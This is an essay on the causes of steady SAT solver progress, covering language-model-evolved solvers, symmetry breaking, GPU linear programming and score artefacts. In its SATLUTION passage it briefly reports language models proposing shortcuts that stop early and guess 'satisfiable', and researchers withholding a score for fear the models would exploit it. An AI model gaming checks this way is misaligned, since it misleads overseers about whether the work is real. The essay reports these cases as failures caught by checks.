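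The models also had to follow written rules. In a trial of 20 cycles without the initial rules, seven cycles failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some of the proposed changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable. The rules banned such shortcuts, and after each cycle the system added new rules based on what had gone wrong. During the main run of 70 cycles, 11 versions crashed on some instances, four gave invalid answers or proofs, and nine were significantly slower. The checks caught these versions, and later cycles did not build on them.

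Yu and colleagues also worried that the models would learn to exploit the scoring formula, so they withheld the PAR-2 score for the first 33 cycles. While the number of solved instances was the main signal, the models concentrated on unsatisfiable formulas. Once the researchers provided PAR-2 and more detailed timings, the models shifted to solving satisfiable formulas faster.

Progress was quick in the first five to ten cycles, when the models combined the strengths of the five starting solvers, and slowed as they moved on to subtler changes. The solvers overtook the 2025 contest winner on the 2024 instances after about 50 cycles and were still improving slightly near the end. The fast start suggests that entrants had left useful combinations untried, even though all the code was public. The contest's rules may be partly why, because they forbid entrants to simply bundle solvers from different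 groups.

The 2025 set was the real test because the models had not used it. The three best SATLUTION solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of its instances. On the same machines, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 and Kissat-public 331, slightly more than in the official contest because the hardware was different. The best SATLUTION solver's lead of 13 instances equals about two years of progress at the earlier pace. The developers ran these tests themselves after the contest, but the improvement clearly carried over to a new set. That set was not entirely independent of earlier contests, since only 184 of its 400 instances were new submissions that year.

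None of the main techniques the team lists puts a neural network inside the solver. Several are bandit rules that adjust the solver's behavior during a run, for instance by changing how much effort goes into shortening clauses. Another stores clause data more compactly. The models also added constraints from BreakID, a symmetry-breaking tool that came with one of the starting solvers. The new code became so entangled that Yu and colleagues could not measure how much each change had contributed.

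People did more than the word "autonomous" in the paper's title suggests. They wrote the programs that checked and timed the solvers, and they fixed memory errors and wrong answers. The models were good at concrete programming tasks but lacked ideas about SAT solving, so in the later stages the researchers chose the broad strategy and left the coding to the models. The paper also presents its results as a victory over "human-designed" winners, although language models had rewritten a key function of AE-Kissat-MAB.

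### An old idea wins in 2026

The organizers separated the two kinds of work the following year. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers flagged as AI-generated or AI-tuned now compete for their own awards and can't win the regular prizes. The regular ranking for 2026 therefore shows what other gains remained to be found, but not whether people or language models produced the fastest solver.

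Satsuma, the tool that helped Kissat win the main track, rewrites a formula to remove some of its symmetry before the search starts. A symmetry, in the definition that Anders, Brenner and Rattan (2024), in *satsuma*, use, is a way of exchanging a formula's literals that leaves the formula as a whole unchanged. Take these two clauses:

1. a, or b
2. not a, or not b

Exchanging a and b gives the same two clauses. The formula has two solutions, one with only a true and one with only b true, and the exchange turns each into the other. A solver needs to look for only one of them, so a symmetry-breaking tool can add the clause "a, or not b", which rules out the second.

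The saving grows quickly with the number of interchangeable parts. A schedule for ten identical machines can have as many as 3,628,800 copies that differ only in how the machines are numbered.

Researchers had worked on handling symmetry for two decades before Satsuma. Methods that handle it during the search remove the most symmetric copies, but they take time and can interfere with the solver's other techniques. Adding clauses before the search doesn't change the solver, but usually removes fewer copies. BreakID, which adds clauses this way, had already helped a version of Kissat take second place on satisfiable formulas in 2024, according to Heule, Iser and colleagues (2024).

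Satsuma's first version recognized more kinds of structure than BreakID, such as a grid of variables with interchangeable rows and columns. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, January 2026) adapted another technique from mixed-integer programming. Their *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (2026) then changed the basic approach. Earlier tools often added so many clauses that formulas and proofs grew much larger. The new method adds only clauses with one or two literals, which the tool can use to simplify the formula.

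In the small example, the added clause "a, or not b" and the first clause "a, or b" together force a to be true, whatever b is. The second clause then makes b false, and nothing remains to search. In a larger formula, each simplification can expose new symmetries, so Satsuma repeats the process until it finds no more or reaches its limits.

Using this method as a first step improved CaDiCaL's PAR-2 score on the 2025 contest set by 22 percent. AE-Kissat-MAB led Kissat-public by 6.5 percent on the same set. The comparison is loose, because the two methods started from different solvers and the Satsuma team tested on instances that were already public. Still, the improvement seems to be recent, because a combination of Satsuma and Kissat ran in the 2025 contest and won no medal.

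Satsuma appears to be human work. Its developers also contributed to the 2026 entry of the parallel solver Mallob. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) states that the entry's code is not AI-tuned and contains no lines from AI systems acting on their own. This statement covers Satsuma as part of Mallob, not the separate main-track entry, but the rules would have barred that entry from the regular prize if it had carried an AI flag. Mallob beat the runner-up in its track by 18 instances, according to SAtRes, so symmetry breaking did well in two quite different solvers.

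### Used-up gains or absorbed newcomers

A group that admits to limited knowledge of solver internals gained about two years on the best entrants for less than $20,000. A few specialists then found another large improvement in a subject with two decades of literature. Neither result should have been possible if engineering had used up the available gains, so Yudkowsky's doubts about how thoroughly fields search for improvements look reasonable here.

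More plausibly, the established program absorbs each newcomer. AE-Kissat-MAB is Kissat with a new restart function, and Satsuma passes its simplified formula to Kissat. The SATLUTION solvers grew out of programs that people had written for the 2024 contest. In chess, Stockfish added a small neural network and later dropped its hand-written evaluation. The winners' names and basic designs would then change little, even if learning had become an important part of the work.

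Absorption can't explain the steady performance trend, though. If the language models' changes to Kissat had been worth ten years of progress, the results would have shown the jump whatever the program was called. However, the number of solved instances could barely have shown a jump that large in 2025, because AE-Kissat-MAB left only 66 instances unsolved in the SATLUTION team's runs. Absorption can at most spread the effect of a good idea over several years, as developers adopt a crude version first and improve it later. Christiano's argument predicts this pattern.

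Open source code isn't necessary for a steady trend either. The leading MILP solvers are commercial products whose developers keep much of their code secret, and their progress shows no comparable jump. Established firms had decades of experience, but the newer Chinese teams that now lead a MIPLIB benchmark could evidently rebuild most of what mattered from published research and their own testing.

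The engineering explanation best explains where learning can begin to help. A new solver has to recreate a long list of unrelated improvements before anyone notices its advantages, as roughly happened with NeuroSAT, whereas a method that modifies an existing solver needs to improve only one part. The first language models used for this were too weak to do much more than that, and the models behind AE-Kissat-MAB all date from early 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so gains of one or two years are better read as a lower bound on what learning can add.

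### Incumbents that engineering did not protect

A more serious objection is that other fields also had heavily engineered systems, and deep learning overtook them anyway. Speech researchers had spent decades refining systems based on hidden Markov models, a statistical method for interpreting sequences of sounds, and had compared them in regular public evaluations. Machine translation had yearly contests and elaborate phrase-based systems, and Google began replacing its own with a neural network in 2016. Weather forecasting is a later case, and its physical models are even older.

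Yudkowsky made a similar point about Go in 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without human games or hand-designed features, and after three days of training it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In that case, removing the accumulated human knowledge helped.

Speech recognition also shows that a new method can break a progress trend even while being absorbed into existing systems. At first, researchers used deep networks to replace the component that matched sounds to units of speech, and kept the hidden Markov model and much of the rest of the system. Error rates still fell sharply, because the old component had caused many of the errors.

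How old the incumbent is and how much work has gone into it therefore don't predict whether learning will break the trend. The kind of engineering matters more. In speech and vision, people had designed rules for judging uncertain evidence, and a network with enough data could learn better ones. Solver developers also write such rules, for choosing variables and deleting clauses, and those are the parts that bandits and language models have improved. But much of their effort has gone into operations that are already exact, such as unit propagation and formula simplification. A network can't make these more correct, so it would have to make them faster to be useful. The SAT Competition organizers describe refined implementation techniques as vital to the field's success, and many of those techniques fit the solver's data to the memory and caches of an ordinary processor.

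## The view that progress followed the hardware the solvers run on

Solver developers put much effort into fitting data to the caches of ordinary processors, so the hardware may account for some of the steady trend. One version of this view is that solver performance rises with general computing power, so solvers improved smoothly because computing power did for decades. The other is that solvers need a fast processor with quick access to memory, so they gained little from the GPUs that made deep learning practical and missed the jump in usable computing power that vision and speech researchers got around 2012.

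### Old solvers on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested the first claim in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* by running old SAT solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one. The old computer, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and 1.5 GB of memory. The new one, from 2019, had 3 GHz Intel Xeon processors and 128 GB of memory. On both machines, each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per instance. The 200 instances came from a standard set built mainly from contests in 2009 and 2012.

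| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new solvers solved 94 instances on the old computer, and the old solvers solved 80 on the new one. If an instance counts as solved when any of a group's three solvers finished it, both groups solved 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The instances may slightly favor the new solvers, because developers had often used this set for tuning.

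The old solvers solved an average of 53 instances on the old computer. New hardware alone added 27, new algorithms alone added 41, and the two together added 138, so about half of the total gain can't be attributed to either one separately. Part of this comes from the choice of instances. Many are of medium difficulty, so a combination strong enough to solve them gains a lot of instances at once. Developers probably also contribute to it by fitting their solvers closely to the machines of the day. MapleSat19, the 2019 contest winner, was the best of the six solvers on the new computer, but on the old one it solved only four more instances than Grasp, which is 23 years older. Fichte and colleagues suspect that heavy tuning for modern hardware is one reason.

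Hardware therefore explains a large part of what users gained, but not most of it. Koch and colleagues also attributed more of the gains in MILP to algorithms than to hardware. A bigger problem for the first claim is that improvement was still fairly gradual when the SAT Museum ran 30 years of contest winners on the same machines, so faster computers can't have directly caused that trend. They may have helped indirectly, by letting developers test more ideas or by making some techniques fast enough to be worth using. Vision researchers had the same steadily improving processors, and their field sped up when they moved to a different kind of chip.

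### The hardware lottery

Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is the best-known statement of the idea behind the second claim. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s. But training a network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which ordinary processors did poorly because all the data had to pass through a narrow channel to memory. Progress came quickly once researchers repurposed GPUs. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

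Logic-based AI once had a hardware advantage, because several special-purpose computers of the 1980s, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, favored logic programming and were a poor fit for neural networks. These machines did not last, and researchers developed SAT solvers on ordinary processors.

Hooker does not discuss SAT solvers, and she concedes that it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on different hardware. To extend her argument to solvers, one has to show that their methods run badly on GPUs and that a method better suited to GPUs would have made a large difference.

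### Why clause learning suits an ordinary processor

A GPU's cores work in groups that carry out the same instruction on different data at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores, and each can follow its own path through a program and fetch a single piece of data quickly. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) compares an Nvidia H100 GPU with a 16-thread Intel processor. In theory, the GPU can do about 100 times as much arithmetic per second and move about 15 times as much data.

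CDCL can use very little of this, because it does almost no arithmetic and each step depends on the one before. In the four-clause example from the first section, the solver could not deduce that d had to be true until it had tried a value for c, and it could not find the conflict in clause 2 until it had set d. Real formulas produce much longer chains of such steps, and after each conflict the next chain starts from a different place.

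A GPU could shorten each step by checking a million clauses at once, but a modern solver already avoids most of those checks. It watches only two literals in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false, so a typical step touches a small fraction of the formula. These clauses are scattered around memory, so the delay in fetching each one matters more than memory bandwidth. They also need different treatment. One may already be true, another may need a new literal to watch, and a third may force a variable's value, so cores that have to act in step would spend much of their time waiting for one another.

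Even a GPU that was good at unit propagation would help only so much. If propagation takes a share p of the running time and the GPU makes it k times faster, the whole solver speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If propagation takes 80 percent of a solver's runtime and becomes 10 times faster, the whole solver runs about 3.6 times faster. Infinitely fast propagation would make it 5 times faster. Running thousands of separate searches side by side on a GPU wouldn't solve the problem either, since each search would take a different path and need its own learned clauses, and GPUs usually have much less memory than large ordinary machines. Some other parts of SAT solving suit GPUs better. Local search, for instance, can evaluate many possible flips independently, but it can't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable.

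MILP has a similar difficulty because each node of the search tree can require different work. Huang and colleagues report that Gurobi gave this as a reason in 2023 for not using GPUs. Its other reason was that GPUs handled sparse linear algebra poorly, meaning calculations on matrices that are mostly zeros.

### Linear programming moves to GPUs

Linear programming comes close to an experimental test of Hooker's argument. For decades, its two main methods were both built around ordinary processors. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions, and each move depends on the last. Touretzky, Luce and colleagues, writing for Gurobi, note that it is hard to run in parallel even on ordinary processors. Interior-point methods move through the middle of the region and solve a large system of equations at every step. GPUs speed up that calculation unevenly, and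 it can take up to 100 times as much memory as the problem itself.

PDLP, a solver first released in 2021, uses a third approach, which adjusts a plan and a set of prices in turn. Take the trivial problem of buying exactly 3 units at a cost of 2 each. Let x be the amount bought and y the price the method puts on meeting the requirement. With a step size of 0.5, each round computes:

new x = max(0, x + 0.5 × (y − 2))

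new y = y + 0.5 × (3 − (2 × new x − x))

When too little has been bought, the price rises, and a price above 2 makes it worth buying more. Starting from zero, x goes through 0, 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.6 and 3.6, overshoots to about 4.3, then spirals in on 3, while y settles at 2. This is a slow way to solve a tiny problem, but even with millions of variables, each round is still just two multiplications of a matrix by a list of numbers plus some simple updates, which GPUs do well.

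The method needed a lot of work before it was useful. On 383 linear programs made by dropping the whole-number requirements from MIPLIB 2017 problems, the basic version reached moderate accuracy on 113 within 100,000 rounds. With better scaling, step sizes and restarts, it succeeded on 371. Both versions ran on ordinary processors. In November 2023, Lu and Yang released cuPDLP, a version for GPUs. It contains no trained network, so its gains show what new hardware can do without deep learning.

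On the same 383 problems, Lu and Yang report that cuPDLP took 12 seconds on average, and the best of three processor configurations of PDLP took 35. On the 20 largest problems the times were 111 and 736 seconds. Moving to a GPU therefore made the method about three times faster overall and nearly seven times faster on the largest problems. (The GPU was also a much more expensive chip.)

Whether this mattered to users depended on how fast competing solvers were. The next table gives average times in seconds for a later GPU version and for Gurobi's two best methods, on problems that Gurobi had first simplified. "Moderate" means a relative error of one in ten thousand, and "high" means one in a hundred million. Size is the number of nonzero entries in the constraints.

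| Accuracy | Size | GPU method | Interior-point | Dual simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 100,000 to 1 million | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 million | 6.5 | 15.3 | 37.6 |
| Moderate | over 10 million | 17.1 | 30.7 | 179.5 |
| High | 100,000 to 1 million | 15.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| High | 1 to 10 million | 21.7 | 16.9 | 27.2 |
| High | over 10 million | 56.2 | 33.5 | 121.9 |

The GPU method was about twice as fast as the next-fastest method on medium and large problems when moderate accuracy was enough. The interior-point method was the fastest in all other cases.

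The software has also improved since then. In *cuPDLPx*, Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) report that by late 2026 their new program was 7 to 8 times faster than cuPDLP on these problems, on the same type of GPU. Some of that gain comes from a simplification step that cuPDLP lacked. Still, a gain of this size in three years is close to the factor of 9 that better algorithms brought to linear programming as a whole in the two decades to 2020. The move to GPUs opened up improvements that nobody had had much reason to look for before.

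### Which problems gain and which do not

The largest speedups come from a few kinds of problem. COPT's developers report that a GPU program solved zib03, a famously large instance, in under 15 minutes, compared with 16 hours for an interior-point method on a CPU. NVIDIA claims a speedup of more than 5,000 times over a CPU-based solver on a large multi-commodity flow problem, in which many kinds of goods share one network. The gain is much smaller on power-system scheduling. PSR, an energy consultancy, found a GPU solver 1.8 times faster than the open-source solver HiGHS when planning 12 hours ahead and 3 times faster for 24 hours.

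A solver three times as fast as HiGHS may be no faster than the best commercial software. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2025) reports independent tests on 65 linear programs in which HiGHS took 22 times as long on average as COPT, a commercial solver, on the same processor.

The simplex method is the better choice for small problems. On 29 small infeasible problems, Gurobi's simplex methods averaged a few hundredths of a second or less, while cuPDLPx averaged about a second. Simplex also ends at an exact corner of the feasible region, which many users need. The other methods stop near the optimum and need an extra step to convert their answer to a corner. This step added 52 percent to the average time of COPT's interior-point method.

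Faster linear programming on GPUs has done little for MILP so far, partly because each linear program in a branch-and-bound search differs only slightly from the one before, and the dual simplex method can start from the previous answer. In March 2026, Mittelmann added results for 233 MILP instances to *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk first given in 2019. NVIDIA's GPU solver cuOpt, running on an H100, found a valid solution for 225 of them, compared with 212 for HiGHS. But cuOpt proved optimality for only 57, compared with 97 for HiGHS and 180 for a composite of commercial solvers.

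### Whether new hardware alone can cause a break

In Mittelmann's tests from October 2025, PDLP on an ordinary processor averaged 421 seconds on the 65 linear programs, and COPT averaged 25. On a GPU, cuOpt, which uses the same kind of method as PDLP, averaged 22. New hardware and better code together made the approach about 19 times faster, but nearly all of that gain was needed to match COPT, the incumbent.

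The fastest GPU program, a version of COPT, averaged 21 seconds, and 15 on a newer GPU in March 2026. That is 1.7 times faster than COPT on a CPU, or about two years of progress at the 30 percent a year that linear programming had been gaining from hardware and algorithms combined. Ten years of progress at that rate would be a factor of about 14. The factor of 1.7 is itself uncertain, because the GPU programs had a shorter time limit in the 2025 tests, so their failures probably counted for less, and because Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* no longer includes Gurobi, CPLEX or Xpress.

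But the average covers large differences between problems. According to *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a website that recalculates these scores, a user who could pick the best solver for each problem would have been about three times faster in January 2026 than one who always used cuOpt, the overall leader. On zib03, the speedup of more than 64 times equals about 16 years of progress at the earlier rate. So a change of hardware can produce a discontinuity on particular kinds of problem if someone has a method that suits the new chip and was not too far behind on the old one, but it did not produce one for linear programming in general.

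Gurobi argued in 2023 that GPUs were a poor fit for its solvers, but by 2025 it was working with NVIDIA on GPU methods for linear programming. This weakens the idea that some problems are unsuited to GPUs, because the main obstacle had been the older algorithms. In principle, somebody could find a GPU-friendly method for SAT as well. But SAT lacks an advantage of linear programming, where a nearly correct answer is often useful and many small corrections will lead from it to the optimum. An assignment that satisfies all but one clause of a formula may be far from any solution, and the formula may not have one.

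The hardware explanation is weakest for deep learning itself. Clause learning could not use GPUs, but the networks that researchers built to guide or replace it did. One of them, NeuroCore, still brought only modest gains to mid-ranking solvers. The learned methods in Wu and colleagues' tests also used GPUs, and they did worse than a classical program running on a single processor thread.

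## The view that the scores hide the jumps

The explanations so far all assume that solver performance did not jump. It may have jumped without the usual scores showing it. When a solver becomes ten times faster, its solved count rises only by the number of instances that used to exceed the time limit and now finish within it. If vision researchers used a measure that exaggerated their gains while solver researchers used one that understated theirs, some of the contrast between the two fields would come from the measures.

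### What a time limit does to a speedup

Let F(log t) be the share of instances that the old solver finishes within t seconds, and let T be the time limit. Suppose a new solver is s times faster on every instance. Within the limit it finishes everything that the old solver would have finished in s × T seconds, so its score rises by:

F(log T + log s) − F(log T) ≈ f × log s

Here f is the slope of F at the time limit. With base-10 logarithms, f is the additional share of instances that a solver solves when given ten times as much time.

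The slope is small when running times spread over many orders of magnitude. Suppose the brute-force machine from the first section, which tests a billion assignments a second, gets 100 formulas, one of each size from 1 to 100 variables. In 5,000 seconds it can test five trillion assignments, enough for formulas with up to 42 variables, so it scores 42 percent. Each extra variable doubles the work, so a machine ten times as fast solves only three more formulas and scores 45 percent. A machine a thousand times as fast scores 52 percent.

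SAT contest winners have recently gained about 1.5 percentage points a year on a fixed set. At that pace, a tenfold speedup on the 100 formulas would look like two years of ordinary progress.

Real solvers do far better than brute force, but their running times also vary enormously. Grace found that the best times in the 2007 to 2011 contests spanned about six orders of magnitude, not counting instances that no solver finished.

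### Runs that go on almost forever

Running times can vary this much even on a single instance. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) ran a backtracking solver 10,000 times on one school timetabling problem. The solver chose each guess by rule, and they had modified it to break ties at random. It found a timetable within 1,000 backtracks in 80 percent of the runs, but in 5 percent it still had none after a million.

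They modeled the long runs with a power law:

P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

X is the number of backtracks a run needs, and C and α are constants. A smaller α means a heavier tail, and if α is below 1, the average of X is infinite. A real search ends, so the law holds only over a wide but finite range. The estimates of α ran from 0.10 for a register allocation problem to 0.67 for one solver on a logistics problem.

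Under this law, making the solver s times faster multiplies the share of unfinished runs by s^(−α). The timetabling problem had an α of about 0.22, so making every step of the solver ten times faster would reduce the unfinished share only from 5 percent to 3.

Gomes and colleagues suggest that a few critical variables largely determine the rest. A solver that picks those first finishes quickly, while one that makes an unlucky early choice can spend almost all its time in a part of the search that contains no solution. The remedy is to restart with new random choices. If the timetabling solver restarts after every 1,000 backtracks, each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success, and the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million. Those ten attempts would use 10,000 backtracks, while the unlucky 5 percent of runs had already used a hundred times as many without success. On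 their hard problems, restarts made solving up to a hundred times faster.

This evidence comes from an older generation of solvers. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) points out that the explanation does not carry over to modern CDCL solvers, which keep their learned clauses when they restart and benefit from restarts even when nothing in the solver is random. However, *Too much information* (2022) found that the running times of CDCL solvers still have long tails. They fit a mixture of Weibull distributions, whose tails are less extreme than a power law's because the average stays finite.

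### Sets that stay hard

Contest organizers also keep replacing the instances. In 2024, the main SAT track had 300 instances that no earlier contest had used (Heule, Iser and colleagues 2024, *SAT Competition 2024*). The organizers of the pseudo-Boolean contest limited the number of easy instances in 2026 because solvers had finished many of the previous year's very quickly (CRIL, *Benchmarks selection*). If every solver became ten times faster between contests, the organizers might choose harder problems, and the next table of results would then look much like the last.

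The test conditions also change. For 2025 the SAT Competition moved its main track from machines with 128 GB of memory to machines with 30 GB, and it cut the time limit for parallel solvers from 5,000 seconds to 1,000. Codel and colleagues report that several runs crashed on the 30 GB machines. The main-track winner solved 327 instances in 2025 and the next year's winner solved 276, but we can't tell from these counts whether solvers got better or worse.

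However, a solver far ahead of its rivals would still finish far ahead on a refreshed set, because all the entrants in one year face the same instances. Progress that everyone shares doesn't show in the yearly tables, but the SAT Museum's reruns do show it.

### The scores of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 results show how much the choice of score matters within one contest. AE-Kissat-MAB, whose restart function language models had rewritten, finished just ahead of Kissat-public:

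| Score | AE-Kissat-MAB | Kissat-public | Winner compared with runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, all instances | 327 | 321 | 1.9% more |
| PAR-2, all instances | 2,264.7 | 2,423.4 | 6.5% lower |
| Solved, satisfiable | 173 | 163 | 6.1% more |
| PAR-2, satisfiable | 715.9 | 1,397.1 | 49% lower |
| Solved, unsatisfiable (by subtraction) | 154 | 158 | 2.5% fewer |

Someone who thinks the scores hide jumps could point to the fourth row, where a solver that nearly halved PAR-2 on satisfiable formulas is 1.9 percent better by the headline count.

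But the 49 percent doesn't mean the winner was twice as fast, because PAR-2 counts each unsolved instance as 10,000 seconds and few instances were left unsolved. The satisfiable ranking covered at most 186 formulas, since with 187 the penalties alone would have exceeded the winner's score. Across 173 to 186 formulas, the gap between the two solvers comes to roughly 120,000 seconds. The winner's ten additional solutions removed 100,000 seconds of penalties. Even if each of the ten took 2,000 seconds to find, they account for about two thirds of the gap.

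The dramatic figure comes mostly from ten solvable formulas, the kind where luck matters most. Gomes and colleagues found heavy-tailed run times on many solvable instances but on no unsolvable ones. A solver can find a solution early by luck, but to prove that none exists it has to rule out every possibility.

In 2026 the contest offered very different amounts of computing power in its three tracks. SAtRes gives the results of the two winners and of Mallob in the cloud track, where it was the only qualified entrant:

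| Track | Solver | Cores | Time limit | Core-seconds per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Satsuma with Kissat | 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | Mallob | 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | Mallob | 800 | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

Running in the cloud, Mallob could use 32 times as much computation per instance as the main-track winner, and it solved 9 percent more instances. This at first looks like the flat curve in the brute-force example.

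The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the solvers and machines differed. SAT Competition ran the main track on a university cluster and the parallel track on Amazon's servers. Core-seconds are also a poor measure of speed, because cores that search side by side repeat some of each other's work. If 32 cores made a solver five times as fast, the shorter time limit would cancel the speedup. Software also mattered a good deal, since Mallob solved 18 more instances than the parallel runner-up with no extra cores.

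The last two rows support the view better, because they use the same version of Mallob. With 25 times as many cores, it solved one more instance under a limit of 200 seconds than it had under a limit of 1,000. That difference in time matters to an engineer waiting for an answer, even though the solved count rose by only one. However, the speed came from the extra cores, so it isn't a hidden advance in algorithms.

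### Turning solved counts back into speed

Whether SAT scores hid a jump depends mainly on the slope f for the contest sets. It is possible to estimate it from the total times that Biere and colleagues published. Let N(t) be the number of instances a solver finishes within t seconds. Its slope on a logarithmic time scale is t × dN/dt, and the average of that slope between zero and the limit is simple to compute:

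average slope = (total time spent on solved instances) / T

On the 2022 set, the 2019 winner solved 245 of 400 instances and spent 240,050 seconds on them. Dividing that time by 5,000 gives a slope of 48, meaning that the solver gains 48 instances when the time grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or about 33 per doubling. That is 8 percentage points per doubling, compared with one in the brute-force example.

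Contest sets have a steep slope because of how organizers choose them. Organizers discard instances that are too easy, and instances nobody can solve don't help rank the solvers. Many of the rest therefore have solving times fairly close to the time limit, so a faster solver can solve more of them. Choosing instances this way hides progress from one year to the next, but it also makes a single year's contest more sensitive to speed.

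With these slopes, the gains of past winners translate into approximate speedups:

| Winner of | Solved on the 2022 set | Instances gained per doubling of time | Speedup since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 201 | 31 | – |
| 2016 | 237 | 41 | 2.0 times |
| 2019 | 245 | 33 | 1.2 times |
| 2020 | 276 | 35 | 1.9 times |
| 2022 | 281 | 34 | 1.1 times |

Over the whole decade, solvers sped up by a factor of about five, or 17 percent a year. These figures are rough because they assume that a new solver is faster by the same factor on every instance and that the slope just beyond the time limit is similar to the slope before it.

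The 2020 jump looks about the same size whether measured by speed or by instances solved. Winners got about 13 percent faster each year from 2012 to 2019, so the 2020 winner's 1.9-fold speedup over the 2019 winner equals a little over five years of progress. It came in one year, which put the 2020 winner about four years ahead of trend, matching the earlier estimate from solved counts. To be ten years ahead, it would have had to be nearly four times as fast as the 2019 winner. On this set, that would have meant solving more than 60 additional instances, which no one could have overlooked.

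The hardware experiment by Fichte and colleagues supports the point about slopes. On average, their old solvers solved 27 more instances on a new computer than on an old one, while their new solvers solved 97 more, because the new solvers had many more instances just out of reach on the old machine. A large speedup can easily produce a small gain in solved instances, as it did for the old solvers, so a flat count is weak evidence by itself. For the contest winners since 2012, the slope was steep enough to trust a flat count.

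Grace avoided the problem by comparing solving times on the same instances. Between one contest and the next, two years later, the ratio of new time to old was spread almost evenly between zero and one. Roughly one instance in ten was therefore solved at least ten times as fast, while about half sped up by less than a factor of two. Times fell by 24 percent a year on hard instances, which had first taken over 100 seconds, compared with 9 percent on those that had taken less than one second. Her method probably understates the overall rate of improvement a little, because it gives too much weight to instances that some solver happened to finish quickly the first time.

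There were many jumps here, but they happened on different instances at different times. Grace's averages exclude instances that no solver had finished in the earlier contest, and some of those must have jumped furthest. Among the formulas João Marques-Silva collected, one took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 and 0.21 seconds in 1996. Another could not be solved until at least 1998 and took 2.9 seconds in 2001. No solver he listed had solved a third. These hand-picked formulas can't show how common such jumps are.

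The view is strongest for a company that solves only one kind of problem. It may see a real break that disappears in the average over hundreds of unrelated instances. The effect could be larger in MILP, where the old solvers could not solve most of a standard collection. But averages could hide a jump caused by one new general method only if the method helped just a small part of each set, and deep learning's gains in vision were not confined in that way.

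### Scores that create jumps

The formula f × log s also implies that scores can exaggerate a modest speedup. If the time limit is 5,000 seconds and the old solver needs between 5,000 and 10,000 seconds for every instance in a set, doubling its speed raises the score from zero to 100 percent. Contest sets contain groups of similar instances, so a milder version of this can happen, and it may help explain the 2023 SAT winner's large lead on that year's set.

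The best-known argument of this kind concerns language models. Researchers had described "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in smaller models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring could explain this. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of L symbols and gets each one right with probability p. If the score counts only perfect answers, then approximately:

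accuracy = p^L

If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets 50 percent of digits right scores 3 percent. At 70 percent it scores 17 percent, at 90 percent it scores 59, and at 99 percent it scores 95. A steady rise in per-digit accuracy therefore appears as a sudden jump in the score. The average number of wrong digits per answer falls more gradually for the same four models, from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.05.

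"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps depend on the choice of score, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Improvement looked sudden under an all-or-nothing score but gradual when errors were counted digit by digit. With many more test questions, even the all-or-nothing score showed that small models, which had seemed to fail completely, did slightly better than chance. In a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had reported.

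Later experiments found thresholds that a smoother score does not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their scores with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually, which in the terms used here is a change of slope rather than a jump. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers scored the probability a model gave to the right answer.

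Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute some jumps to chance in training in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They reset the top layers of a small language model to random values, trained it again on text that included multiple-choice questions, and repeated this 80 times. With one mixture of training text, some of the resulting models scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing. A continuous score also separated the two groups. Across their experiments, the chance that a model would land in the better group usually rose gradually with scale, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a jump.

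Another objection is to the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen tasks for sudden improvements. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would fall below the screening threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt switches in how models behave during training, even when the score is a difference between two probabilities.

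These replies limit the argument but don't refute it. An all-or-nothing score can make smooth progress look like a jump, but some jumps are real. Checking whether a score has distorted a trend requires a second measure of the same systems, such as the conversion to speed for SAT solvers.

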